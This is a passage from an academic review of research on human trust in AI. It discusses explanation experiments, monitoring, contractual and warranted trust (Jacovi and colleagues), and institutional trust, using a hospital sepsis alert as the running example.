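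A fourth experiment, with 800 people, suggested why. The clear model put people at a significant disadvantage when they saw no notice, but not when a red notice pointed out that an apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. The researchers suspect that people who were taking in the model's numbers overlooked what was odd about the apartment unless they had priced it beforehand or read the notice.

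The researchers had used the same numbers to choose the unusual apartments. They saw from these that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they say this flaw would have been harder to exploit with a black box. So seeing the model's internals helped specialists who were looking for its faults, but was useless or slightly harmful to laypeople who were pricing one apartment after another.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed a weakness in the earlier evidence that explanations help people use AI. Several groups had found that people made better decisions with an AI that explained itself, but in nearly all of those studies the AI would have done better still on its own. In one task, spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. When an AI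 is that much more accurate than its users, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their score, even if they cannot tell when it is wrong.

They therefore chose tasks and examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge whether beer reviews or book reviews were favourable, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was a neural network that got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions right. Every assisted group saw the AI's answer and its confidence in it. Some groups also saw an explanation, either phrases picked out by LIME or a passage or short argument that one of the researchers had prepared. Each condition had about 100 people.

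On beer reviews, people alone scored 82%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, better than either people or the AI alone. When they also saw LIME's explanation of the answer, they scored 88%. The one-point difference was not significant because individual scores had a standard deviation of five or six points. Explanations brought no significant gain on the other tasks either.

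In these averages, two opposing effects largely cancelled out. On beer reviews and logic questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, people did about 5% better on the AI's mistakes when they saw an explanation, perhaps because most readers could spot those mistakes anyway and had learned to be wary.

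Explanations prepared by a researcher did not significantly improve accuracy over LIME's, which suggests that poor explanations were not the problem. The team also tried giving reasons for both answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. This made people less inclined to agree with the AI in those cases, but no more accurate overall. Even so, on beer reviews, 70% of those who got the researcher's version of these explanations called the AI useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

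The confidence figure is information about performance, since it estimates how often the AI is right in cases like the one on the screen. Every assisted group saw it, so the experiment does not show how much the figure itself helped. It shows only that adding explanations brought no detectable further benefit. The network's raw confidence matched its accuracy poorly, so the researchers corrected it using other reviews for which they knew the right answers. Participants could not check this correction.

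These experiments were short, and their participants were not trained operators. Bansal and colleagues' reviewers spent 13 minutes on average, whereas Lee and Moray's operators had three days with their juice plant. Professionals may learn more from explanations over months of use, but explanations can also mislead experts. Bansal and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations led data scientists to overtrust models they were considering for deployment.

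By 2026 researchers had not settled whether making a system interpretable leads people to trust it more. Everett and colleagues call the evidence mixed.

### Explanation as monitoring

Ferrario and Loi define trust as relying on something with little or no monitoring. Muir and Moray's operators did monitor the automation less when they trusted it, but Lee and See would count monitoring as behaviour, not as trust. On Ferrario and Loi's definition, an explanation fosters trust only if it helps to justify the belief that a system is trustworthy and that belief then leads the person, with good reason, to monitor the system less.

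They describe four physicians to show that belief in a system need not determine how closely someone monitors it. A well-trained physician knows the system's error patterns, has good grounds for believing in it and seldom checks it. A careful colleague has equally good grounds but checks anyway. An enthusiast skips the checks because other doctors praise the system or because it is pleasant to use. A newcomer has no opinion yet and checks everything. Explanations would have to give physicians the same good grounds for belief as the well-trained one and lead them to check as seldom.

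Ferrario and Loi think this implausible. The evidence that a system is reliable comes from testing it on many varied cases, and a black box that has passed such tests deserves more confidence than an explainable model that developers have tried on only a few. Physicians who consult an explanation usually do so to check an output that looks suspicious, which is monitoring. Explanations may help developers find faults, but it is the repaired system's performance in tests that justifies relying on it.

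This seems right for any single case but less convincing over a long period. A physician who has seen explanations for a hundred images may discover that the system fails on blurred ones, and reasonably stop checking the sharp ones. Ferrario and Loi answer that explanations can increase later trust only if they have led developers to make the system more reliable. Yet the well-trained physician in their own example came to trust the system partly by discussing its internal logic at length with the engineers who designed it.

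The argument leads to a different conclusion when the person who trusts is the patient. She relies on a physician who uses an AI, a pair that Ferrario and Loi call the AI-user dyad. In their example, a dermatologist's diagnosis from a photograph of a skin lesion differs from that of an AI, which is on average more accurate than physicians with his experience. He checks which parts of the image contributed most to the AI's answer, finds that they are far from the lesion, and follows his own judgment. This closer monitoring makes the pair more reliable and gives the patient better reason to leave the diagnosis to them. The public can therefore trust the AI only if it can trust physicians to keep monitoring it.

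Ferrario and Loi suggest that explanations may make physicians who use AI more reliable, but they say this needs testing. The experiments so far count against it, at least for laypeople. In Bansal and colleagues' study, explanations did not make people working with an AI more reliable. A dermatologist may do better because he knows enough about skin to recognise an absurd explanation. A hospital could find out by comparing diagnoses made with and without explanations, but Ferrario and Loi doubt that patients would ever see the results, since a physician who did badly would face stigma. They accept explainability as a substitute for the missing data, which works only if someone has already shown that explanations make physicians more reliable.

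### From calibration to responsivity

Human-factors researchers were meanwhile changing their view of what operators needed. In *Trusting Automation* (2021), Erin Chiou and John Lee revised the model that Lee had written with Katrina See in 2004. Their reasons were that automation had become more capable and organisations had fewer layers of hierarchy. In such workplaces, they saw the operator as a "co-operator" of the automation and thought a machine's ability to resolve conflicting goals might matter more than its reliability.

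Lee and See had told designers to aim for appropriate trust. Chiou and Lee no longer treat even well-calibrated trust as the goal and instead want designers to support a continuing process of trusting. That process depends on the situation in which person and machine make decisions, the signs they exchange, the sequence of their interactions and the strategies they follow. One reason to give up calibration as the main goal is that it requires the machine's capability to stay stable long enough to measure. If the machine and the person keep adjusting to each other, that capability depends partly on what the person does.

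Chiou developed the idea in a later paper with Jessica Lee, *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*. They describe the older research as treating the operator as an information processor with limited resources, who supervises a machine and needs the right facts at the right time. They agree that the operator needs those facts, but in complex work people often have to decide while facts are missing or while one party knows more than the other, and too much information can wear them down until they hand the decision to the machine. Their relational view treats the human and machine together as the smallest unit of analysis, because how the two work together cannot be calculated from how each performs alone.

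The quality they want in the machine is responsivity, the ability to anticipate what a situation requires and respond usefully. They propose five criteria, which the sepsis alert can illustrate:

- Ability: the alert has the data it needs, and warns staff when a laboratory result is missing.
- Human-centredness: it detects that the nurse has overlooked a warning and contacts someone else.
- Collaboration: it makes clear whether she or the program will notify the doctor.
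- Contextualisation: it takes account of a change in the ward's laboratory equipment.
- Prioritisation: it keeps to the hospital's goal of catching sepsis even when she would prefer fewer interruptions.

The criteria are preliminary. The project team derived them from 15 known problems in human-machine work and began checking them against published research. The team found substantial support for each criterion but had not yet tested a finished scoring scheme on people. Without that test, it is hard to know whether responsivity predicts anything that reliability and good design do not.

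The revision still relies heavily on the individual operator, who needs timely information and has to use her judgment when plans fail or values conflict. She needs to understand the algorithm less, because she can learn from working with the machine whether it responds sensibly to her. That suits a learned system better than the 2004 model did, provided the system interacts with her often enough, which an alert that reaches each nurse less than twice a month hardly does.

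The patient is not part of this pair, and the operator does not necessarily choose the goals that the machine is supposed to put first. In Chiou and Jessica Lee's military example, the commander's goals take precedence over those of the person working with the machine. Chiou (2024) asks who decides whether a system has met an expectation: the organisation's evaluators, the courts or society at large. A nurse can judge whether the alert is useful on her shift, but she would need records from other wards, and someone to analyse them, to find out whether it serves the hospital's patients as a whole.

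## Contractual trust and the test for warranted trust, 2014 to 2021

Nobody can judge whether a machine has met an expectation until someone has stated it. In the juice plant the expectation was obvious, since everyone knew what the pump ought to deliver, but people can expect different things of a sepsis alert. The hypothetical alert described earlier catches 80% of septic patients, but only one in five of its warnings is right. A nurse has good reason to trust it to catch most cases, but not to trust that most of its warnings are right. In 2021 four computer scientists proposed that any discussion of trust in AI should name such an expectation, which they called a contract. They took the idea from philosophers writing about trust between people.

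### Commitments between people

Many philosophers had held that to trust someone is to rely on her goodwill. In 2014 Katherine Hawley replaced goodwill with commitment. In her account, one person trusts another to do something if she believes the other has a commitment to do it and relies on her to keep it. She distrusts the other if she believes the commitment exists but does not rely on her to keep it. Where there is no commitment, neither trust nor distrust applies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* mentions her example of someone who reliably brings too much lunch to work. A colleague may come to count on the leftovers, but she has no grounds to feel betrayed on a day without them, because nobody promised them to her.

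Hawley's main argument was that earlier accounts of trust could not explain distrust. *Trusting What Ought to Happen* (Tallant, 2022) recounts her case against Russell Hardin, who held that we trust people when we expect them to treat our interests as part of their own. Distrust would then presumably mean refusing to rely on someone whose motives we think are bad. Hawley imagined an honourable opponent who campaigns to have her imprisoned for crimes she did not commit. She cannot rely on her opponent's help and knows that her opponent wishes her ill, but she need not distrust them, because the campaign is entirely open and honest.

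Hawley used "commitment" broadly, to cover promises and whatever else a person takes on with a role, even if it is unspoken and unwelcome. The commitment does not have to be made to the person who relies on it. If your daughter's friend promises her a lift home from a party, and you then drink too much wine to drive, you are trusting the friend to keep a promise she made to your daughter. A patient could similarly trust a vendor to keep its promises to her hospital, but she would have to know about them, because trust in Hawley's account includes a belief that the commitment exists.

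Jonathan Tallant accepted most of Hawley's account in *Commitment in Cases of Trust and Distrust* (2017) but offered a counterexample. In his example, Hilary believes that an online shop has promised delivery by Christmas and will keep its promise. She still buys the present from a local shop, because it is cheaper there and she likes to support local companies. She recognises the online shop's commitment and does not rely on it, so Hawley's account wrongly implies that she distrusts the shop. Tallant therefore counted a failure to rely as distrust only if it comes from doubts about the other party's reliability. He held that trust requires only the belief that one could rely on the other party if the need arose.

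Tallant also introduced the term "contractual trust" for trusting someone to do a particular thing, such as lock the door, rather than trusting them in general. The term is a little misleading because he had no contract in mind.

In 2022 Tallant found a further problem with both Hawley's account and his own repair of it. In his example, Elizabeth has ordered food for an important dinner when a friend tells her that the company is sincere but hopelessly incompetent. She believes the company has made a commitment and expects it to break that commitment, but she goes on relying on it because it is too late to order elsewhere. Both accounts imply that she still trusts the company. Tallant concluded that a person who trusts must also believe that the other party will do what it ought to do.

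### Contracts with a machine

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) cite Hawley and Tallant but redefine contractual trust as the belief that the trusted party will stick to a specific contract. The contract can be any useful behaviour that someone expects of a model, such as accuracy, privacy or equal treatment of two groups, and it may be unwritten. A person takes on a commitment in Hawley's sense, whereas this contract resembles a specification, which a machine can meet without taking on anything.

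Jacovi and colleagues show why the contract matters with a model that is right half the time, no better than a coin toss. If an explanation showed that the model was mostly right about one group of loan applicants and mostly wrong about another, a loan officer could tell when to follow it, even though its overall accuracy had not changed. They conclude that what people call trust in a model's correctness depends on whether the user has access to the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

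In their definitions, H is a human, M a model and C a contract:

- Trustworthiness: M is trustworthy to C if M is capable of maintaining C.
- Trust: H trusts M to C if H perceives M as trustworthy to C and accepts vulnerability to M's actions. H's objective is to anticipate that M will maintain C in spite of uncertainty, so there is no trust if H perceives no risk.
- Distrust: H distrusts M to C if H perceives M as not trustworthy to C and therefore does not accept vulnerability to M's actions.
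- Warranted trust: H's trust in M to C is warranted if M's trustworthiness causes it. This holds if someone could, at least in theory, manipulate M's capability to maintain C so that H's trust would change.
- Unwarranted trust: H's trust in M to C is unwarranted if it does not meet this condition.
- Warranted distrust: H's distrust is warranted if M's lack of trustworthiness causes it.

Trust here includes a belief about capability, so the definitions fit Elizabeth's case. She no longer thinks the company can deliver on time, so she no longer trusts it. The definitions also allow for people who neither trust nor distrust. Jacovi and colleagues say that a loan applicant can trust a credit-scoring model, provided she has a choice about its use. The patient who has never heard of the sepsis alert has no choice about whether it is used.

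They restrict the scheme to machines to which users attribute intent. They say a user who does not attribute intent to a machine merely relies on it, as she would on a stool. A nurse who regards the alert as a thermometer would therefore fall outside the theory. Yet none of the definitions depends on what she thinks about the machine's intentions, and they fit her case well enough.

### The polished interface

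The definition of warranted trust is the most original part of the paper. A user's trust in a model's accuracy is warranted if the accuracy caused it, so that making the model less accurate would reduce her trust. A user who trusts a model because its interface is polished will often be right, since a developer with a large budget can afford both a polished interface and an accurate model. But her trust is unwarranted, because it would stay the same if someone made the model less accurate and left the interface alone.

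This test requires an intervention. A comparison of many products might find that users trust the accurate ones more, but it would not show that accuracy caused the trust, since the budget could explain both the accuracy and the screens that users liked. Jacovi and colleagues cite research by Marzyeh Ghassemi and others in which an interface increased doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly increasing the doctors' accuracy. Lee and See describe a similar case, in which a research article seemed more trustworthy when it appeared next to a formal photograph of its author.

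Unwarranted trust can turn out well, because the model with the attractive screens may be accurate. The bioethics article *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, which builds on these distinctions, argues that such trust is still a problem. It describes a patient who trusts a sound AI system because it is convenient, and who gets the same good treatment as a patient who has looked into its approval and record. But someone who trusts whatever is convenient will also trust a convenient system that is dangerous.

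A person can have calibrated trust without warranted trust, although Jacovi and colleagues treat the two as the same. A nurse may trust an alert because she likes its screen, and her trust may happen to match the alert's reliability. A bad software update could then leave her trusting the alert too much without noticing.

Sociologists usually judge trust by its result and call it justified if the trusted person did not betray it. Jacovi and colleagues explain that intentions and chance make it hard to judge people by their capability. Someone who is able to help and fully intends to may catch a cold and fail. They argue that a causal definition suits machines better because machines have no intentions and their capabilities are well defined. The claim about capabilities is optimistic for a machine in use. The sepsis alert's capability on a given ward depends on which patients come in, how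 promptly the laboratory reports and whether staff record temperatures.

### Judging the reasoning

Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two sources of warranted trust. Intrinsic trust comes from the model's reasoning, as when a patient trusts a doctor who supports her claims with respectable studies. The user must understand how the model really reasons, and that reasoning must match what the user already considers good reasoning. An explanation alone is not enough, because a layperson can follow every branch of a small decision tree for a specialised medical question and still not know whether the branches are right.

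The user does not have to check everything. A patient need not understand the studies behind her doctor's advice if she knows that they are respectable and support it. Someone who believes that the number of commas in a text is irrelevant can gain some intrinsic trust in a text classifier by learning that it ignores commas. But an accurate, clear explanation can be useless if it concerns features the user has no expectations about. Jacovi and colleagues add that explanations should also increase distrust in a model that cannot maintain its contract. By that standard, the explanations in Bansal and colleagues' experiments on beer reviews and logic questions did poorly, because they made people more likely to accept the AI's mistakes.

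In *Whether to trust*, Frame, Coulthard and colleagues (2024) argue that people use machine learning partly because it can find relationships that experts have missed. When a model outperforms experts for this reason, its reasoning must differ from theirs, so a specialist who compares the two will find a mismatch exactly where the model is most valuable. Frame and colleagues conclude that even experts can then have only extrinsic trust, which rests on outside assurances.

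The conclusion is too strong if experts can check some of the reasoning. A doctor may not be able to judge why a pattern in 115 measurements predicts sepsis, but she can reject a model that relies on the patient's room number. Ruling out absurd reasons removes some grounds for distrust, but it is much weaker than confirming that the model reasons well. The nurse with the sepsis alert can do little checking of either kind.

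### Judging the evaluation

Extrinsic trust comes from the model's behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses or a degree from a demanding school. Jacovi and colleagues describe it as essentially trust in the evaluation. It requires both a trustworthy model and a trustworthy evaluation, meaning one that a model can pass only if it can maintain the contract. They list three ways to gain extrinsic trust.

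Trust in a model can rest on three kinds of evidence. The first is an expert's opinion of the model's reasoning or behaviour, which gives non-experts a reason to trust it and is called trust by proxy. The second is data from deployment, where the cases are real, but nobody controls which ones turn up and the right answers may never become known. The third is a test set, a collection of cases for which the evaluators already have the answers. Test sets usually differ from the cases a model handles in use, but evaluators can build them for a specific context. To check for racial discrimination, for example, they can compare a model's results on large groups of people of different races.

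Evaluation with data depends on three assumptions. The data must accurately represent their source, with correct answers and a mix of cases that suits the contract. The process that produces the data must not change much over time. The measure must match the contract, so that a model scores well if it can maintain the contract and badly if it cannot.

Each assumption can fail for a sepsis alert. If evaluators count as septic only the patients whom doctors treated for sepsis, they leave out every case the doctors missed. If the hospital replaces its laboratory equipment, last year's results may no longer hold. Accuracy can also be a poor measure. In the invented emergency department where 20 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, a program that never fires would be 98% accurate but useless, because it would miss all 20.

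Sometimes no measure matches the contract. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of fairness, which researchers define formally in several ways, including equal rates of favourable decisions and equal error rates across groups. Each measure captures part of what society means by fairness, and no model can satisfy them all. An evaluator who reports that a model is fair has therefore chosen a contract, and people who rely on the report may have had a different one in mind.

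Most people can trust a model only by proxy, relying on an expert's judgement of it, but Jacovi and colleagues leave this kind of trust largely unexamined. They point out that the expert may have nothing at stake in the model's decisions. In that case, by their definition, she does not trust the model, just as a teacher is not trusting a pupil by marking the exam. She has judged whether the model is trustworthy, and someone else takes the risk. Jacovi and colleagues do not settle who counts as a trustworthy expert, which they call a question of trust between people.

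This leaves a gap in the theory. A nurse might trust an alert on the advice of a hospital adviser who is a fraud and praises every product. The causal test correctly classifies her trust as unwarranted, because damaging the alert would not change what he tells her. But the test does not help her tell the fraud from a competent adviser, since both would give her the same assurance while the alert is working.

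### The protocol on a hospital ward

The definition leads directly to an experiment in which researchers measure a person's trust in a model, change how trustworthy the model really is, and measure the trust again. They can handicap the model, improve its predictions or replace it with one that is always right. Jacovi and colleagues take how much the trust changes as an indication of how much of it was warranted.

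They also require that the user be at risk, which rules out anyone who already knows the answer or would lose nothing if the model were wrong. They applied rough thresholds for effort and harm to seven collections of language tasks that researchers use to study explanations, and only two or three passed. They write that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. The juice-plant experiments would probably not meet this standard either.

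To apply the protocol to the sepsis alert, researchers would first specify a contract, for instance that at least one in five of the patients it flags has sepsis. They would ask nurses how confident they are that the alert meets this contract, and check that the nurses consider a false or missed warning possible and harmful. Damaging an alert in use on a ward would endanger patients, so the researchers would use a simulator that replays old records. One group of nurses would get an alert with the same screen, training and endorsements, but whose warnings are right only one time in twenty. Because trust can change even when the alert does not, the researchers would add a comparison group that keeps the original alert, although the protocol's three steps do not mention one. If average trust fell from 7 to 4 out of 10 in the first group and from 7 to 6.5 in the comparison group, the damage would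 account for 2.5 points of the first group's 3-point drop.

That figure would not mean that 2.5 of the original 7 points were warranted and 4.5 were not, because a nurse might have good reasons to keep some confidence in a damaged alert. The protocol can show that one group's trust responds more than another's to the same damage, but not how much of a single nurse's trust is warranted.

The simulator also presents alerts faster than a nurse would see them on a ward. At the UC San Diego rate, she would see about 20 alerts a year, roughly four of them correct. If the proportion of correct alerts halved, she could expect two. But even with the original alert, about one nurse in five would see two or fewer correct alerts in a year by chance. Researchers who repeated the experiment on a ward and relied on her own observations would probably find hardly any change in her trust, even if she paid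 close attention.

The researchers would be wrong to conclude that the nurse's trust was unwarranted. If the staff who ran regular checks at UC San Diego found that the alert had become worse, they could warn her or switch it off, and her trust would then change because the alert had changed. The experiment can detect this indirect connection only if the researchers let those checks run. A simulator with one nurse and one screen has no such checks, so the experiment measures only what she can find out for herself. To calculate the strength of the indirect connection, the researchers would need the error rates of whoever does the checking. The definition covers both direct and indirect connections, since it does not specify how a change in the model must reach the user, but the protocol as described deals with a single interaction.

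Researchers could also study the committee that bought the alert. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) distinguishes cooperative tasks, in which people decide case by case how much to use a system, from delegative ones, in which they accept or reject it as a whole. The nurse has a cooperative task, but the committee's is closer to delegative. The committee may keep the alert in use while it gets slightly worse and then withdraw it altogether.

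Frame and colleagues criticise the protocol on three grounds: it is hard to control and repeat in the real world; it suggests that trust changes in proportion to trustworthiness, when it may change in steps; and it measures an attitude, when what matters is whether people who acted on a recommendation were better off. They prefer to record whether users intend to follow a recommendation, whether they do, and whether it helps. They illustrate this with a three-month trial of a sleep-improvement system with ten people.

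The practical objection is sound, as the need for a simulator shows. The point about steps applies if the size of the change is read as the amount of warranted trust, but it doesn't affect the definition, which a sudden drop satisfies as well as a gradual one. Outcomes are worth measuring, but they don't show whether trust was warranted, since good results can follow from lucky trust. They are also hard to measure. Frame and colleagues describe an analysis of sepsis treatment in intensive care in which mortality was lowest when doctors had given the doses that a model would have recommended. The doctors had never seen the recommendations, so the analysis could only estimate the effect of following them.

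### An individual's trust

Jacovi and colleagues discuss contracts, experts and evaluations, but they take the user to be an individual person, not an organisation. They think that parts of the work apply to organisations too. An institution may supply the expert whose opinion serves as a proxy, and it may supply documents. They recommend the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI as a source of useful contracts, and they match these with documents in which developers describe their data and models. In both cases the institution helps an individual decide whether to trust a model, much as it did for Lee and See's operator.

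Jacovi and colleagues explicitly leave trust in the developer out of their model. People who have suffered discrimination may have more reason to trust a tool if they feel its makers represent them, and Jacovi and colleagues accept that this affects how such people use it. But they class this as trust between people, which their definition of warranted trust does not cover. One clinician interviewed by Henry and colleagues described using the sepsis tool as applying its creators' judgment, so the theory does not classify her trust as either warranted or unwarranted.

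It is hard to defend the distinction that an outside expert's opinion can produce warranted trust in a model but confidence in its developer cannot, because a vendor's engineers may have tested the model more thoroughly than any outside expert. The distinction should depend on whether the person giving the assurance would change it if the model changed. An engineer who reports her own test results could meet that condition, while a celebrated consultant who never looks at the results would not. A vendor's commercial interest makes it less likely to report bad news, which is a reason to check its reports but not to treat them as different in kind.

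Later work gives institutions a larger role. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* adapts extrinsic trust into what it calls external trustworthiness, which rests on rigorous evaluation and, in an addition to the earlier account, on proper regulation. The paper allows that a patient who cannot assess a system herself may rely on a formal criterion, such as approval from a medicines regulator, if suitable randomised trials support the approval.

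### Who has made the commitment

Hawley held that trust requires a commitment. A software model has not made one, so it seems that nobody can trust it, and calling a specification a contract does not change this. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, point out that philosophers who argue this way do not consider AI systems untrustworthy either, because on their view neither term applies to such systems. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group behind the European guidelines, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense".

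One reply is to find an obligation that belongs to the machine. Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, discusses an attempt to derive this obligation from the system's function, so that a program for diagnosing cancer ought to diagnose cancer. He thinks this works well for diagnosis but would make too many other systems untrustworthy. A program whose function is to overcharge customers is also a problem for this approach, because it would meet its obligation every time it overcharged someone.

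Jacovi and colleagues reply differently. They agree that AI has no real intent, but say that the developer's intent shows in which contracts the model can maintain. They chose the word "contract" partly because it implies an obligation on the developer. This answers the objection, but it fits poorly with their decision to leave trust in the developer for future work. Their theory includes a test of the model's capability but no test of whether the developer will meet its obligation.

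Suppose the vendor of a sepsis alert promises to tell hospitals whenever fewer than one in five of its warnings are correct. The vendor would keep this promise by reporting that the alert had deteriorated, and would break it by failing to check, even if the alert still worked. The hospital has commitments too, such as testing the alert on its own patients and having enough nurses to respond. A full account of the patient's position would have to name each commitment, who made it and what would show that they had broken it.

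Hawley herself raised another doubt about moving the contract to a company. Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, reports that by 2017 she had come to think that people can rely on organisations but do not need a concept of trusting them. She argued that an organisation's statements come out of internal procedures rather than being freely chosen, and that much of the blame we direct at organisations belongs to their members or to society. Bennett grants that it may be a mistake to resent a company as one resents a person, but he thinks that organisations do choose their words. In his example, residents suspect a factory of polluting their water. They can take the company's public statements at face value, examine the evidence it gave the regulator, or test the water themselves. Only in the first case can the company mislead them simply by what it tells them.

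A hospital can treat the alert's vendor in the same three ways, by believing the brochure, reading the validation data or running its own trial. If it believes the brochure, it relies on the vendor's word, whether or not the vendor feels anything about that. For Bennett, trusting a group means relying on it because one thinks well of its commitments and its capacity to act on them. This is enough for contractual trust in a company, because a company can make commitments, record them and organise its staff to fulfil them, and others can find out whether it did.

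### Trust that responds too little

The other objection is that the causal test can count trust as warranted even when it barely responds to a change in capability. Suppose the alert's warnings fall from being right one time in five to one time in fifty, and a nurse's trust falls from 8 out of 10 to 7.9. The alert's capability has affected her trust, so by the definition her trust is warranted, though she still has great confidence in a nearly useless machine. Lee and See would say that her trust has poor resolution.

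The wording also allows odder cases, because it sets no limit on how drastically someone may change the model. A nurse who trusts the alert because of its screen would still lose faith in it if it flagged every patient and visitor in the building. Someone could in theory make it do that, so her trust counts as warranted, even though the paper uses it as an example of unwarranted trust. The wording also does not specify whether trust must rise or fall when the model changes. A damaged alert that fires more often may look more vigilant, and a nurse who trusts it more for that reason also passes the test.

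Jacovi and colleagues partly answer this objection. They admit that treating warranted trust as all or nothing is unrealistic because trust varies by degree, and their protocol measures how much it changes. A nurse whose trust falls by a tenth of a point would have very little warranted trust. But the size of the change means little unless we know how much the model's capability changed and how much trust should have changed in response, and the paper gives no rule for determining either.

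A hospital could supply the rule, for example that the alert is not worth having if fewer than one in ten of its warnings is right. Researchers would then reduce the alert to that level in the simulator, keep everything else the same, and see whether nurses stopped treating a warning as enough reason to call a doctor. A nurse would do very well on this test if her trust stayed constant until that point and then collapsed, but would fail if it fell by only a tenth of a point. On the ward, with 20 warnings a year, a nurse could not tell for herself that the alert had reached the limit, so she could respond in time only if someone who had counted the errors told her.

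## Trust in institutions applied to AI, 2021 to 2025

A nurse who relies on someone else's count of the alert's errors believes something she cannot check. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig argued that this can be more rational than trying to work everything out oneself. If an expert has good reasons for a belief, and a layperson has good reasons to think so, then the layperson has good reasons for the belief too, even if she could not follow the evidence. Experts often depend on each other this way. Hardwig's example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work behind it.

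Hardwig's layperson still needs grounds for believing a particular expert, but the patient does not know who tested the sepsis alert. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann had already described a kind of trust that does not depend on knowing the people involved, which he called system trust. People accept money because they expect the monetary system to keep working, whatever they think of the people who run it. System trust includes trust in the system's own controls, since outsiders can hardly inspect them.

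The sociologist Anthony Giddens wrote in 1990 about "expert systems", meaning the bodies of technical and professional knowledge that organise everyday life, not computer programs. Someone who climbs the stairs at home relies on architects and builders she has never met. People meet these systems only at "access points", where representatives deal with the public in person. Giddens gave the example of cabin crew, whose relaxed manner may reassure passengers as much as safety statistics do. That manner is not evidence that the plane is safe, because the crew would be just as relaxed if a mechanic had overlooked a crack in the wing.

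### People who did not choose the system

In *The Sanction of Authority*, Knowles and Richards (2021) used this sociology to explain why the public might distrust AI. Most research on trust in AI concerned people who knowingly use a particular system. Knowles and Richards wrote about citizens without technical training, who often encounter AI without noticing, and argued that models of the individual user do not fit them.

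Their example of such a model comes from Ehsan Toreini and colleagues, who built on Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's account of ability, benevolence and integrity. A person forms a belief about how trustworthy a system is, decides whether to accept the risk of relying on it, and then acts. The outcome affects what she believes next time. Lee and See's operator goes through much the same sequence.

The patient has little ability to judge the sepsis alert for herself. To form a sound belief about it, she would need technical knowledge and time to follow its results, and the same for every other system that affects her. To decide whether to accept a risk, she would need to know roughly what the risk is. Knowles and Richards add that people also ask whether AI is good for society, which is a different kind of question from whether to rely on a colleague for a task.

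Even if she managed both, she could not act on her decision. Toreini and colleagues accept that people may behave as if they trusted a system when they do not. Knowles and Richards object that if the patient behaves the same way whether or not she trusts the system, it is unclear what her trust is for. She also has no way to punish a bad system. A customer who distrusts a shop can go elsewhere, which gives the shop a reason to improve, but the alert's vendor loses nothing if the patient distrusts the alert.

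The point about action is the strongest because it separates the patient from the nurse. Both lack the knowledge and experience to judge the alert well, but only the nurse can ignore it. Knowles and Richards, writing before ChatGPT, went too far when they said that members of the public are not users of AI. By early 2025, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, had found that 66% of people in their international survey used AI intentionally at least every few months. The same person may now choose to use a chatbot and also be the subject of a hospital's alert, and the argument applies only to the alert.

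### AI as an institution

Since people cannot judge each system, Knowles and Richards propose that the public can only trust or distrust "AI-as-an-institution". By this they mean the rules for organisations that make and use AI and the resources for enforcing those rules, not the companies themselves. Someone who trusts the institution believes that the rules lead companies to build sound systems and use them responsibly. If harmful systems still reach the public, both the institution and the systems' makers have failed.

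In Lee and See's terms, trust of this kind has almost no functional specificity, because it is the same for a good alert and a bad one. This is harmless only if the rules remove the bad alerts. Knowles and Richards accept this condition and want a way to weed out harmful systems so that the rest deserve trust. It is less clear why "AI" should be the category people trust. Different bodies regulate medical alerts, credit scores and chatbots, and a patient could reasonably trust the rules for one and not for another.

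They take their account of what an institution consists of from Giddens, who called its dimensions signification, legitimation and domination.

Signification is the shared meaning of symbols, and people learn little from a symbol they interpret in many ways. A patient infers that a person in a white coat is a doctor because she knows how hospitals work. She could likewise infer something about the sepsis alert from the words "FDA-cleared", but she might think they mean the FDA has shown that the alert saves lives, when they mean only that the FDA found it substantially equivalent to a product already on sale.

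Legitimation concerns norms and the sanctions that make them visible. Suppose the norm is that vendors must report honestly how often their alerts are right. If patients hear that a vendor lost its certificate for inflating its figures, they have some reason to think the norm is real, and they have reason to think it isn't if the vendor goes on selling the alert unpunished.

Domination is the power to enforce. It includes control over things, such as the hospital's ability to switch off the alert, and authority over people, such as a regulator's right to demand records from the vendor. Knowles and Richards think trust is stronger when checks and balances limit this power than when everything depends on the goodwill of whoever holds it.

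The dimensions also have to fit together. A certificate that an alert is safe would mean little if the issuer had no right to see the test results. In 2021 Knowles and Richards found many published principles for ethical AI but little guidance on how to follow them, and too few regulators with the skill and power to enforce them. They thought public distrust came from an awareness of these gaps and had little to do with people's poor understanding of AI. They argued this from theory, without a survey or experiment of their own.

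### Facework

People form an impression of an institution from its representatives. The sociologist Erving Goffman used the term "facework" for what people do to stay consistent with the image others have of them. Giddens later applied it to the staff at access points. Frens Kroeger, who studies trust in organisations, then defined it more narrowly as conduct in which representatives visibly use an institution's rules and resources in ways that signal trustworthiness.

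In the hospital, the nurse is both the operator and one of these representatives. She might tell the patient that a program has flagged them, that a nurse examines everyone it flags, and that staff check its results every two weeks. This would be facework in Kroeger's sense because it refers to the rules, which a calm voice alone does not do.

Knowles and Richards encourage regulators and companies to announce when they find and withdraw a harmful system, explain how rigorous a certification process is, and be plain about what AI cannot do. They warn against hiding failures, letting each company certify itself, and making grand promises about future AI. A withdrawal is probably the most informative of these signals, since someone had to find the fault and have the power to act. But a regulator could publicise one small case and ignore larger ones, and news of a withdrawal might frighten people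 rather than reassure them. Knowles and Richards do not report testing either possibility.

### Documents for auditors

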